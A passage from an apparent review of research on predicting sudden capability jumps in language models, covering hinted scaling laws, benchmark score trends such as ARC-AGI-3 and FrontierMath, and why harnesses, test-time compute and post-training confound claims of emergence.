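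However, Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. They therefore forecast the rest of a rise that had already begun. The formula shows why the start of such a rise is hard to see. If ten times more compute halves −log Q, each tenfold increase replaces the score with its square root, so a model at 5% is followed by models at 22%, 47% and 69%. The two models before it would score 0.25% and 0.0006%, which an ordinary test can barely distinguish from zero.

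Other recent forecasts leave a similar gap. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict a model's future accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tests was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves fitted to the average loss. This suggests that averaging the loss discards useful information. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that researchers had not tried earlier methods on hard reasoning tests, such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming.

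### Seeing below the threshold with hints

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, tackled the flat stretch directly by making hard tests easier in small steps. They used Delphi, a series of openly available models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. On GSM8K these models scored close to zero up to about 10²² operations, and the largest scored 25.9%. A graph of these scores would look like a standard case of emergence.

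They gave the models part of a worked solution with each question. In one version, they showed a random half of the solution's words and masked the rest, and every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7%. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, and extra help acted much like extra compute. In another version, a stronger model that could see the solution influenced the choice of each token.

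The researchers fitted one curve to all the scores, with compute and the amount of help as inputs, and then set the help to zero. Using the second kind of hint and only models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, they predicted the score of the largest model, which used about a thousand times more compute, to within 3 points. An ordinary fit missed by 13 points, and by 12 even when it included models trained with up to 10²² operations. Across several model families and three tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

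The jump on GSM8K was predictable only from scores with hints. The small models apparently already had part of what the task requires, which is evidence against a sudden start at 10²² operations, at least for this test and these models. The result also reveals a weakness in Wei and colleagues' definition, since whether an ability counts as emergent can depend on the forecaster's skill.

The result has limits. The fitted curve includes a floor, so the predicted score still starts rising from zero at a definite point. Completing a partial solution may also require different abilities from solving a problem unaided. The main comparison also leaves out model families in which every member scored zero without hints, where the method could have wrongly predicted success. A safety team trying to predict whether a larger model will gain a dangerous ability would need to know how often such false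 alarms occur.

### The record of frontier models

The strongest current models are far beyond the range of these experiments. Most of the evidence about them is public test scores ordered by release date, and the apparent trend depends on which score one plots.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. It reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score has grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Its September 2026 analysis found that the best score had grown by 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. The index began rising faster in 2024 and has risen fairly steadily since.

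Scores on single benchmarks have risen much faster. ARC-AGI-3, run by the ARC Prize Foundation, tests models in interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. The revised version of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.50% as the best score by a leading model when the test was released in March 2026. In July, the foundation's page *Claude Opus 5* reported a score of 30.2% for that model. In September, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, the software that presents the tasks to a model and passes on its moves.

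| Measure | Earlier best | Later best |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 150 (August 2025) | 167 (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |

The last row shows scores on Epoch's hardest set of mathematics problems, which QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch says in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) that it corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the corrected Tier 4 set has 43 problems instead of 50.

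### Why the index and the benchmarks leave the question open

An index can rise steadily even if every test in it changes abruptly. Suppose an index is the average of 50 tests, and each year ten of them jump from 0% to 100%, on different dates. The index rises by 2 points at each jump and by 20 points a year, in a nearly straight line. The quantization model explains a smooth loss curve in the same way.

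A fast rise on one benchmark is equally compatible with steady progress. If a model's odds of solving a task double with every 2 points on the index, then at 15 points a year the odds grow 181-fold annually, enough to raise a test score from 1% to 65%. Designers tend to choose tasks that current models fail, so scores on new tests often start near zero, with the steep rise still to come.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose faster than in that example. If one treats them as chances of success, the odds of success grew about 335-fold between March and September, while Epoch's trend implies a gain of about 7 index points. The odds would have doubled with every 0.8 points. This may be because the environments all depend on the same few abilities, or because developers improved their models at this kind of task in particular. The odds grew about 86-fold from March to July and about fourfold from July to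 September, but a smooth S-shaped curve can pass through all three scores, so they do not require a jump.

The same model can also get very different scores with different harnesses. On the day Astra scored 62.7%, it scored 99.9% with another of the foundation's harnesses, which used features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context. The foundation uses the lower score for comparisons with other models. The weights were the same in both cases, so no phase transition or other effect of compression during training can explain the 37-point difference.

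A model's score also depends on how much compute it uses to answer. Krajewski and colleagues found that, on a programming test, −log of the pass rate falls as a power of the number of attempts, and falls faster for models with more training compute. If the exponent were 0.5, a model that solved 20% of problems in one attempt would solve 45% in four and 67% in sixteen. A developer who lets a new model work longer on each task can therefore raise its score in a way that looks like an effect of scale.

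After pretraining a model on text, developers train it further to follow instructions, reason at length or use tools, and this later training also varies between successive models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this later training often brings out latent abilities, and that models with similar training compute can differ widely as a result. Two releases a few months apart may differ in size, data, later training and effort spent on answering, and a sudden gain could come from any of these.

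Testing for a transition requires knowing at least the control parameter, which here is scale. Developers have not published the training compute of the closed models of 2026, so outsiders cannot plot these scores against scale. Release dates are a poor substitute because newer models differ not only in scale but also in every other improvement made in the meantime.

Open series such as Delphi have known compute, repeated seeds at most sizes and a single training recipe, but their models are small. Training Delphi's largest model took 10²³ operations, about a third of what OpenAI used for the largest GPT-3 model in 2020.
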